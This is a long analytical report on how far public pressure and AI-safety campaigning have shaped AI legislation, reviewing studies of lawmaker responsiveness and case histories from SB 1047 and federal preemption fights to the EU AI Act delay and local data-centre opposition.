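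PauseAI UK has described how it could grow large enough to matter. In one scenario it has 10,000 dedicated volunteers, with up to 20 in each constituency who email their MP and turn up together to request a meeting. In early 2026 it had about 20 people who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who reliably came to events. It gave itself a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms the world, or 50% if it could afford ten staff. In another scenario, turnout doubles every seven months until a disaster brings a million people to Westminster. Starting from 1,000, turnout would take almost six years to reach a million at that rate, so if AI automates its own research in 2027, most of the million would have to come because of the disaster.

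The September sign-ups may be more valuable than the marches. If 30,000 people joined a mailing list, there would be about 46 for each MP. If one in ten wrote a letter in their own words, a typical MP would get four or five, probably more than most had received on the subject before. Organisers could also focus on closely fought constituencies instead of spreading their effort evenly. If they found 1,000 willing people across 20 of these seats, each MP would hear from about 50 voters, and some of those MPs won by only a few hundred votes.

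## How lawmakers respond to public attention: statistical and experimental studies

An MP who hears from 50 worried voters may press a minister about AI, or may only send polite replies. Campaigners count on the first response, and some politicians encourage them to expect it. Saskia Bricmont, for example, asked PauseAI for more public support. Several kinds of research are relevant to how often lawmakers act on such messages, though most of them study attention or policies other than AI.

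### Tweets from the public and from Congress

The most direct study of AI is *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), by Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University. Schiff collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff then used keyword lists to identify three frames: innovation (economic growth and research), ethics (bias, privacy, human rights and safety) and competition (mainly the race with China).

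Schiff counted the messages in each week and asked whether Congress tweeted more about AI when the public did. Comparing the raw counts would be misleading, because any two numbers that rise over three years look related. Let *y* be the number of AI tweets from Congress in week *t*, and *x* the number from the public:

yₜ = a + b·xₜ + nₜ

Here *n* is everything else that affects Congress's tweeting. An ordinary regression assumes that *n* in one week has nothing to do with *n* in the next, which is wrong here, since a hearing can keep members tweeting for a month. Schiff therefore gave *n* a time-series model of its own, known as ARIMA. In the version behind all the results on the public's influence on Congress, *n* changes each week by a new random shock *e* plus a fraction θ of the previous week's shock:

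nₜ − nₜ₋₁ = eₜ + θ·eₜ₋₁

Subtracting last week's regression from this week's gives

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = b·(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) + eₜ + θ·eₜ₋₁

The estimate of *b* now depends on whether the weeks in which the public tweets more than it did the week before are also weeks in which Congress does, so a shared upward trend is no longer enough to produce a result.

The table shows the changes associated with a rise of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in the public's weekly tweets. The p-value is how often chance would produce an effect at least that large if the two series were unrelated. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

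| Frame | Extra tweets from Congress per week | Usual number | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 1.49 | 6.66 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 2.28 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 1.98 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 0.81 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The figure for the usual number of all tweets looks low, since 1,477 tweets over three years is about nine a week. From that baseline, the increase would be nearer 16%. With either figure, the 535 members of Congress together posted one or two more tweets a week.

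Schiff concluded that Congress responds to the public about AI in general and about innovation, but not especially about ethics. The conclusion about ethics is less well supported. The ethics result was not statistically significant, but chance could also explain the gap between 0.46 extra tweets for innovation and 0.26 for ethics, so the data don't show that Congress responds more to talk of innovation than to talk of ethics.

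### Who was following whom

When Schiff reversed the regression, a rise of one standard deviation in Congress's tweets was associated with only 2.4% more tweets from the public, which seems to show that Congress follows the public rather than leading it.

The contrast between 22.4% and 2.4% is less informative than it looks. In a simple regression, the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in *x* equals the correlation between *x* and *y* multiplied by the standard deviation of *y*. Since the correlation is the same in both directions, the percentages can differ just because Congress's handful of tweets varies more, relative to its average, than the public's 31,000 a week. Schiff's models are more complicated, but the p-values (0.003 in one direction and 0.002 in the other) suggest that both regressions detected the same link.

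Schiff's other method, vector autoregression, is better suited to finding out which group moves first. It predicts each group's tweet count from all three groups' counts in the previous two weeks. The public's tweets explained about 9 to 10% of the variation in Congress's, and Congress's tweets did not explain the public's to a comparable degree. The public therefore tended to move first, but this doesn't show that it influenced Congress. When a company unveils a striking new system, enthusiasts tweet about it within the hour, while a congressional press office may take a week. The public's tweets would then predict Congress's even if no member had read them. Schiff acknowledges that the models leave out such events.

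The sample is also unrepresentative, because people who tweeted #AI in 2018 were more likely than the general public to work in technology or sell it. The study ends three years before ChatGPT, when few voters had an opinion about AI and few companies had much reason to lobby about it. Most importantly, members of Congress can tweet about AI without committing to anything, so Schiff found at best evidence of agenda-setting, which comes well before a vote.

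Congress's interest in ethics grew for some other reason. Between 2017 and 2019, the share of its AI tweets that used the ethics frame rose from almost zero to about half, while the public's share rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Academics, civil liberties groups and journalists are more likely causes than the hashtag. This is some evidence for trying to influence policymakers directly rather than through the public, at least on a subject that most voters haven't yet noticed.

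Studies of other issues have mixed results. Pablo Barberá and colleagues examined 100 topics in 2019 and found that the general public did not lead Congress, although more attentive groups, such as a party's own supporters, had a modest influence. *Bottom Up?* used more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021 to test whom state legislators respond to. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a publisher of teaching materials, the legislators responded reliably to debates in Congress and to people in their own states, and less to regional media. A campaign that can't get the attention of Congress may therefore do better with state legislatures, such as those in California or New York.

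### An email experiment on state legislators

Random assignment avoids the problem of outside events, because a news story affects every group in an experiment equally. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly every one in the country.

Each office received one of six emails at random, all inviting legislators to a webinar on AI. As Schiff and Schiff explain in an article for the London School of Economics, some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition system misidentified him. Others offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The control emails instead described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and international competition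 and one about ethical and social harms.

Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. The ethical version did as well as the economic one with lawmakers of both parties. This is stronger evidence than the tweets on whether lawmakers will listen to ethical concerns, because the researchers assigned the messages at random.

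The percentages are relative increases. If 10% of offices had engaged with the control email, a 34% increase would bring the figure to 13.4%, and most offices would still have ignored it. Clicking on a story about a wrongful arrest is also a small action, and the aide who does it may never mention the story to the legislator. Offices in states that had not yet passed an AI law engaged more, as did offices in well-staffed legislatures, presumably because they had someone to read the email.

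A similar result in another field makes it less likely that the AI experiment's result was a fluke. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials on substance use, each involving thousands of emails. But those emails went to legislators who had already championed the subject, and few legislators have championed AI safety.

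Changing a legislator's position is harder. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. Policy information from the lobbyists had no detectable effect on legislators' positions, but the same information did when it came from a legislative staffer. A passionate citizen advocate was also less persuasive than the staffer. An AI campaign might therefore achieve more by briefing a committee's nonpartisan staff than by meeting its chair again.

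### When legislators learn what their voters want

None of those emails contained information about the legislators' own voters, which a mass campaign is supposed to provide. Political scientists have tested the effect of such information separately, on issues other than AI.

In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed people across New Mexico about a spending proposal that the state legislature was about to consider. They sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. In Michigan, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole arranged for constituents to phone randomly chosen legislators in support of an anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it.

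These are the most encouraging results for mass advocacy, because the studies measured legislators' votes. They suggest that some legislators don't know what their voters think and will act on those views once they learn them. The opportunity to inform legislators should be large for AI, because the subject is new and many of them have made no commitments on it. The Australian aide who had never heard a constituent mention AI would have had little evidence of what voters thought about it.

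But neither proposal threatened the plans of some of the world's richest companies. A legislator who learns that voters want an anti-bullying law can please them at almost no political risk. American state legislators are also freer to ignore their party than most British MPs, so the 12-point effect in Michigan's legislature might be much smaller in Parliament.

Lawmakers also have to want information about public opinion for it to influence them. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 American legislators to look at an online dashboard of opinion in their own districts. Only 11% did, and those who looked became no better at judging what their constituents thought. Butler and Adam Dynes found that officials who were shown letters from constituents rated the writers they disagreed with as less well informed. A lawmaker who thinks AI risk is science fiction may therefore dismiss even a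 hundred letters about extinction as the views of poorly informed voters.

Timing may explain why the New Mexico and dashboard studies had different results. Butler and Nickerson gave legislators a single poll result about a vote they were about to cast, while Kalla and Porter offered a large collection of opinion data to browse at any time. If so, a poll or a burst of calls in the week of a committee vote would influence lawmakers more than the same effort spread over a year.

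### What officials themselves think about AI

Public pressure matters less if officials already agree with the public. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 504 a year later.

| Share who thought government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
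|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The gap between the parties halved in a year, from 32 points to 16. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's effects up to 2100. The share expecting a positive impact overall fell from 37% in 2022 to 22% in 2023, while the share expecting a negative one rose from 35% to 55%.

Pew's polling shows that public concern jumped over almost the same months. Officials may have followed their voters, but they also read the same news and tried the same chatbot, and the two surveys can't separate these explanations. Still, officials' support for regulation rose 18 points in about a year, so a lack of willing politicians may not last long after a shock.

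Local officials don't regulate the companies that build the most advanced AI. Most officials (57%) thought they were unlikely to face any decision about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make one.

State legislators have more power over AI, but the best survey of them is small. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices. The usual formula gives a margin of error of almost 9 points, which doesn't account for the likelihood that the 2% who replied were unusually interested in AI. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators.

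The members who replied agreed on generalities but disagreed about methods. Almost all (96%) supported careful management of AI, 65% wanted to start regulating immediately, and 73% thought its social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators should take more seriously. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight, and 8% would have let the industry regulate itself. The American public shows much the same pattern, agreeing almost unanimously on an off switch but dividing clearly by party on harder questions.

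Jacobson and colleagues also asked legislators whom they would listen to on AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, but they also gave more weight to members of the public. Democrats gave more weight to academics, the federal government and international bodies. On ethical questions, both parties on average ranked academics second out of seven. A campaign might therefore send constituents to Republican offices and professors to Democratic ones, though a survey of 129 people is weak evidence on which to base a national plan.

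Their case studies of early state laws suggest that bills won support from both parties when they treated AI as a new problem rather than as part of an old dispute. In Idaho, a bill on the algorithms that help courts decide about bail passed unanimously after its supporters stopped talking about racial bias and asked only for transparency. In Colorado, the debate about algorithms in insurance stayed on racial discrimination, and legislators voted along party lines.

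Loss of control to a superintelligence is a very new problem for legislatures, and neither party is closely identified with it. That gives it an advantage over frames such as bias, and possibly over jobs, which could revive familiar arguments about unions and business. But the early consensus was on transparency, which members of both parties could vote for because it cost companies far less than a halt to training new models would.

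*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, by Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, covers more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 roll calls between 2019 and 2022. Democratic and liberal legislators were more likely to support bills that protected consumers from AI, while votes on bills to promote the AI industry showed no clear party pattern.

They also found that states passed fewer AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high, which they attribute to legislators' fear of seeming to neglect people's jobs. This is evidence against the view of some campaigners that job losses will lead to regulation, but unemployment in those years came mostly from the COVID-19 pandemic. If voters blamed AI for a future rise in unemployment, legislators who didn't regulate it would seem to be neglecting jobs.

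### Whether policy follows opinion

The largest body of evidence covers every kind of policy. In 2003 the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed the published research and found that public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases researchers had tested. The effect was stronger on more salient issues, and it remained strong after researchers allowed for interest groups and political parties. On this evidence, campaigners who can make AI salient have a good chance of having some influence on policy.

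Researchers usually start from opinion polls, which mostly cover subjects already in the news. *Democracy's Denominator* starts instead from hundreds of issues on the national agenda between 1947 and 2000, and reports little or no relationship between opinion and policy. Lawmakers may therefore respond to opinion only on the few subjects voters follow. AI is somewhere between those subjects and the ones voters don't follow, since pollsters now ask about it every week but very few Americans name it as the country's most important problem.

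The best-known pessimistic study is Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 proposed changes in US policy that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income range and at the 90th percentile, and identified which major interest groups supported or opposed it. Then they checked whether the government had made the change within four years.

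On its own, support from average citizens predicted a proposal's adoption quite well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When Gilens and Page put all three influences into one model, that coefficient dropped to 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. With the other influences held constant, a proposal's chance of adoption stayed near 30% regardless of how many average citizens supported it, but rose from 18% to 45% as support among the affluent went from one in five to four in five. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens often got their way, but only because richer people happened to want the same thing.

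If the finding is right, a campaign that persuades millions of ordinary voters about AI will have almost no effect on policy unless it also persuades the well-off or recruits powerful groups. Critics have challenged the finding in two ways.

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, reanalyzed the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of the rich and of the middle agreed on 89.6% of them. They disagreed on only 185. The rich won 98 of those (53%) and the middle won 87 (47%), a difference that could easily be chance. When two groups agree so often, a regression has little information to separate their influence. The rich did have some advantage in getting new policies passed. The government adopted 37% of the changes that only the rich wanted and 26% of those that only the middle wanted.

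Peter Enns has argued for a decade that average citizens do better than Gilens and Page suggest. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, he found that policy ends up roughly where it would if politicians followed the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied that policy matches middle-class wishes too rarely to satisfy the middle class. Enns quotes and disputes that reply in *Reconsidering the Middle*.

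In May 2026 Enns made a more technical criticism. Gilens's earlier research had looked only at policies on which income groups differed in their support. Enns, in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears when somebody combines them. An invented example shows how:

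| Who likes the policy more | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| The rich | 30% | 30% |
| The rich | 50% | 40% |
| The poor | 50% | 20% |
| The poor | 70% | 30% |

In each half of the table, 20 points more support among the poor raises the chance of adoption by 10 points. In the combined table, the chance is 30% at 30% support, averages 30% at 50% support, and is 30% at 70% support. The poor therefore seem to have no influence, although politicians responded to them in both halves.

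The statistician Andrew Gelman questioned Enns about this in a blog post, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026). Gelman accepted the technical point but doubted that it changed the political conclusion much, because policies were still more likely to be adopted when the affluent liked them more than the poor did, as in the top half of the table. Enns replied that politicians could hardly be tracking the gap between two income groups, so something else must explain the difference. They agreed that data on the top tenth or fifth of earners reveal little about billionaires, who matter a good deal in AI.

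Enns makes the stronger case on the narrow question of whether ordinary people have almost no influence. The claim that they have almost none was the strongest reason to think that mass advocacy must fail, and it no longer looks well supported. But some influence may not be much, and other results from Gilens and Page don't depend on separating the rich from middle-income people.

When a narrow majority of the American public wanted a policy change, it happened within four years about 30% of the time. When 80% wanted it, the figure rose to 43%. Popular proposals usually fail because the American system has many points where somebody can stop a bill. On this record, mandatory safety standards for AI, which had 86% support in Quinnipiac's poll, would have a little under an even chance of being adopted within four years. The AI Futures Project thinks AI will automate its own research sooner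 than that.

The same bias helps the public when a campaign tries to block a change. A federal preemption law would also be a change, and few voters want one, so the industry faces the same obstacles in Congress that hold up safety standards. Campaigners probably have a better chance of protecting state laws than of passing national safety standards.

Gilens and Page's results on interest groups matter more for AI than the dispute about income. Business groups together had nearly twice the influence of mass-membership groups, mainly because about twice as many of them took part in a typical issue. An individual group of either kind had about the same influence. The membership groups in the data were very large organisations, such as labour unions and the retirees' organisation AARP, so PauseAI is unlikely to match Google. But a union that chose to use its political influence on AI might matter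 as much as one large company. The teachers' and actors' unions behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration may therefore be more valuable than their small share of marchers suggests.

### Business and quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared the rules on hostile takeovers in several rich countries to explain when business loses. Managers cared intensely about these rules and voters hardly at all, and managers usually got the rules they wanted, mainly through their expertise. Politicians deferred to them, they sat on the committees that drafted the rules, and journalists had little reason to look closely. When a subject became prominent, as executive pay sometimes did, those advantages shrank because politicians had voters to worry about. Gilens and Page note that E. E. Schattschneider had made a similar point decades earlier,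 that business tends to beat ordinary citizens when few people are watching.

AI now attracts a lot of public attention, which by this account should weaken the companies, but only some parts of the subject get that attention. Voters can follow a fight over whether to ban superintelligence or protect children from chatbots. Far fewer will follow an argument over how much computing power brings a model under the law, or whether a developer may choose its own auditor. Those details can decide whether a law covers the most dangerous systems, and the companies know more about them than anyone else.

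Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen later argued that technology companies have another source of strength, because people who rely on a service may side with it against a regulator. Hundreds of millions of people now rely on AI products. So far they haven't defended the industry, and in Rutgers' survey daily users were about as worried as everybody else. They could still do so if a law threatened to take away a tool they use for work.

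Public attention can therefore lead to a hearing or a vote while the companies still shape the text. Officials often settle the technical rules months after a bill passes, in consultations that few voters have heard of. A campaign that wants those rules to constrain the companies needs some people who can read a draft standard and propose better wording. It also needs to keep enough supporters interested that officials expect somebody to notice if they give in to the companies.

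## What happened to AI bills under public pressure, 2024 to 2026

California's SB 1047 was the first serious test of whether a popular AI safety bill could survive organised opposition from industry. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, passed the legislature in August 2024 and covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to do so.

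### SB 1047 and SB 53

The AI Policy Institute found that 59% of Californians supported the bill in July 2024, then 65% and 70% in August. A poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, whose question mentioned startups and heavy fines, found 28% in favour and 46% against.

Three groups sponsored California's AI safety bill, SB 1047: the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth organisation Encode Justice and the Economic Security Project. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union and more than 100 employees of leading AI companies supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. After the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, accepted amendments, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

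Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds majority, but it had not done so for more than forty years.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It omits the earlier bill's audits and duty of care, and caps penalties at $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for companies that spend billions on computing.

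Newsom's stated reason for the veto is hard to accept as the full explanation, because SB 53, which he signed, also applies mainly to the largest models and the richest companies. Public opinion can't explain the change either, since concern in Pew's polling hardly moved between 2024 and 2025. The bill had changed much more. Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice after the veto, and Wiener built SB 53 around their recommendations. Anthropic endorsed it, and the other companies fought it much less fiercely than the vetoed bill. The best rival explanation for the success of SB 53 is therefore that it mostly required things the industry was prepared to do.

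Public pressure may still have contributed. A governor who vetoes a popular bill has some reason to sign a milder one, and the academic report that the milder bill built on might not have existed without SB 1047. But public pressure did not preserve the provisions that would have burdened the companies most.

### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which would have stopped California from applying SB 53, which Newsom had not yet signed. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill if she had.

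The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. Advocates often cite the result as proof that the public can beat the AI industry.

The vote to strike the moratorium doesn't show that 99 senators opposed preemption, and many of them supported later versions. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, only four Republicans had to join them. Once four were willing, the other Republicans had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. Even Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, voted to strike it.

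Several groups had reasons to oppose it:

- Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, objected that Congress was taking power from the states. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had also written to Congress.
- Child safety organisations feared that it would cancel state laws on chatbots and social media.
- Musicians wanted to keep laws against AI copies of their voices. Tennessee had passed one in 2024.
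- Populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon saw it as a gift to technology billionaires.

Polling by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, found that voters opposed the moratorium by about three to one.

The actions of Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, are the best clue to which of these mattered. Two days before the vote, she agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for child safety and for artists' voices and likenesses. She abandoned the deal when critics, including child safety advocates, said the exceptions wouldn't work, and then led the amendment that removed the moratorium. She would apparently have accepted a moratorium on laws about catastrophic risk if the deal had protected children and musicians.

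Public opinion probably made it safer for Republicans to defy their leaders, and organised groups gave them specific reasons to do it. People worried about superintelligence were part of the coalition, and some of their organisations worked hard on the campaign, but the vote would plausibly have gone the same way without them. The episode does support Culpepper's account of quiet politics, since the moratorium passed when almost nobody was paying attention and was defeated within six weeks of becoming widely known.

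### Four more attempts at preemption

The industry's allies tried again in November. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new preemption language. House leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They gave up in early December after much the same coalition objected.

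President Trump then acted without Congress. He couldn't repeal state laws himself, so on 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration disliked. The order also called for a preemption bill that would leave child safety laws alone, which suggests the White House had learned from Blackburn's objections.

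Public campaigns could not vote down an executive order, so lawyers took up the fight over it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes one group involved, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, as having contested every federal preemption move since that December.

The 2026 proposals offered some federal oversight in exchange for limits on state laws. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft,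 and House Democrats rejected it within hours. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that offered more than earlier proposals. It would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block the release of unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which drew on a Reuters story. The draft would still override state laws.

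| Date | Proposal | What it offered in return for overriding the states |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | Nothing |
| November 2025 | Language for the defence bill | No settled federal standard |
| December 2025 | Executive order | A request for a later federal law |
| June 2026 | Obernolte–Trahan draft, three years | Audits of leading companies twice a year |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models |

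Newsom vetoed a duty of care in 2024, and two years later one was in a draft that the industry's allies might have to accept to get any preemption. The repeated defeats surely led to larger concessions, because nobody offers audits to people who can't stop a bill. But senators may also have become worried about the models themselves after Jacob Coxon's resignation and the reports of AI agents hacking companies, both in September. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers that month.

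None of the preemption proposals had become law by early December 2026, so California and New York keep their statutes. The dispute now moves to a new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers from January. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that many new members want strict regulation but that any bill must survive a veto by a president who prefers a light touch. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. For the next two years, Democrats will most likely be able to block preemption on its own and Trump to block regulation on its own, so only a trade between them could pass.

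### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The original text barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Supporters cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers favoured the bill.

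Governor Kathy Hochul waited six months to sign the act. The technology industry lobbied her for changes, and in November the pro-AI network Leading the Future announced that Bores would be its first target in the coming elections. Hochul signed in December, about a week after Trump's order, but only after the legislature had promised to amend the act. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The amended act is close to SB 53, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates an office to oversee the companies.

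California's SB 53 is again the best rival explanation. It already required companies to do most of the same things, so a second state could copy those requirements at little extra cost. Public support of 84% didn't protect the most far-reaching clause. It may have helped Hochul to sign the bill in defiance of Trump, but that was not a hard choice for a New York Democrat facing re-election.

The act takes effect in January 2027, so no company has yet had to comply with it.

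### Europe's delay

The EU delayed part of its AI Act after passing it. The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. It also proposed to drop the requirement that companies make sure their staff understand AI. The Parliament and the member states agreed on the delay in 2026, with some changes.

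Europeans had not asked for the Commission's proposal. In an EU survey published in early 2025, 84% of respondents said that AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and transparency, and more than 100 civil society groups campaigned against the proposal. But the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-machine maker ASML, had publicly asked for a two-year pause, and the Trump administration was pressing the EU to loosen its technology rules.

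Missing technical standards are also a good explanation for the delay. Companies were supposed to show that they met the law by following these standards, but the bodies that write them were badly late. Without them, a firm would have had to guess what compliance meant. The Commission would probably have wanted some delay even if no company had lobbied for one, although the missing standards don't explain why it also cut duties.

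People who worry about catastrophe lost less than it appeared from the headlines, because the delay did not affect the act's separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. But hardly any voters follow the timetable of an EU regulation, and a majority that approves of a law can do little to defend it if nobody tells them when it is under threat. The delay caused no outcry in Europe like the one over the American moratorium.

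### A ban in Congress and a promise in Britain

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development, outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Within days, a sponsor-friendly poll found 68% support for it, and a surge of protest that month brought it more attention than most of Sanders's bills receive.

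The bill has not become law, and nobody expected it to in three months. A ban would need to pass the House, win usually 60 votes in the Senate, and get either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. Casar seems to have concluded that a narrower ban has a better chance. The magazine Reason reported in November that he was making a ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress. Wiener also narrowed his approach after the SB 1047 veto, but AI that builds better AI is arguably the most dangerous thing a ban could cover.

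The British government has taken up the campaigners' language. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must remain in control of AI and warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

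Burnham did not announce a bill, despite Labour's manifesto promise, the statement that ControlAI had persuaded lawmakers to sign and a parliamentary committee's call in September for legislation. He indicated that international principles should come first. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of British respondents said that laws would make them more comfortable with AI.

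This is an unusually clear case of agenda-setting, because a prime minister has adopted the issue but postponed the decision. Campaigners, who protested in Downing Street that autumn, can claim some of the credit. But Burnham's warning about self-improvement closely follows what AI researchers were saying in public at the time, and Britain needs a theme for its upcoming G20 presidency. Industry opposition may not be the main reason there is no bill. A British law would bind few of the companies that build the most advanced models unless they chose to keep selling in Britain, so a minister can honestly argue for an agreement first, though ministers could use the same argument to delay a bill indefinitely.

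### Residents against data centres

The best record against the AI industry belongs to people who live near proposed data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Most of them don't campaign about AI safety.

A data center developer usually needs a zoning decision, a connection to the power grid and often a tax break. Local officials control at least one of these, and residents can attend in large numbers when a council decides. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The second quarter had fewer, with 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

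That makes 120 projects and almost $200 billion in half a year, but there are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Data Center Watch sells detailed reports on political risk, so it benefits when readers worry about that risk. Its totals combine blocked and delayed projects, and a delay may last only a few months. A company that loses in one county may also build in the next. In Superior, Wisconsin, the council passed a one-year moratorium because Google had proposed a $2 billion centre across the border in Hermantown, Minnesota.

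Some councils now restrict data centres before anyone proposes one, even in places where PauseAI has little following. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists Harpersville, Alabama, which adopted a six-month moratorium in August although no developer had applied, and Independence County, Arkansas, which banned new data centres until 2031 because of its limited water supply.

Ballot measures provide the most direct evidence. Ballotpedia (2026) found that American voters had decided four local measures on data centres by August 2026 and had chosen tighter limits in all four. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a CNBC count of 41 more measures in ten states on 3 November. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of them. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that a bipartisan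 group called Conserve Ohio helped ten Ohio cities and villages try to add restrictions to their charters. All ten measures passed, several with more than 70% of the vote.

Such measures mostly reach the ballot where residents have already organised against data centres, so the 40 out of 41 result is weak evidence of how people would vote in towns where nobody gathered signatures. Voters could also choose only yes or no. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a local ban was lower when guardrails were also an option.

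#### Why local opposition wins

Opponents of data centres have beaten richer adversaries, despite having smaller majorities than AI safety standards do, because of who makes the decisions and how. Their wins could also be read as showing that concern has more effect when it is local and concrete. In a September 2025 poll cited by Fortune (2025), 44% of Americans would have welcomed a data centre nearby, so opposition was far less widespread than support for AI safety standards.

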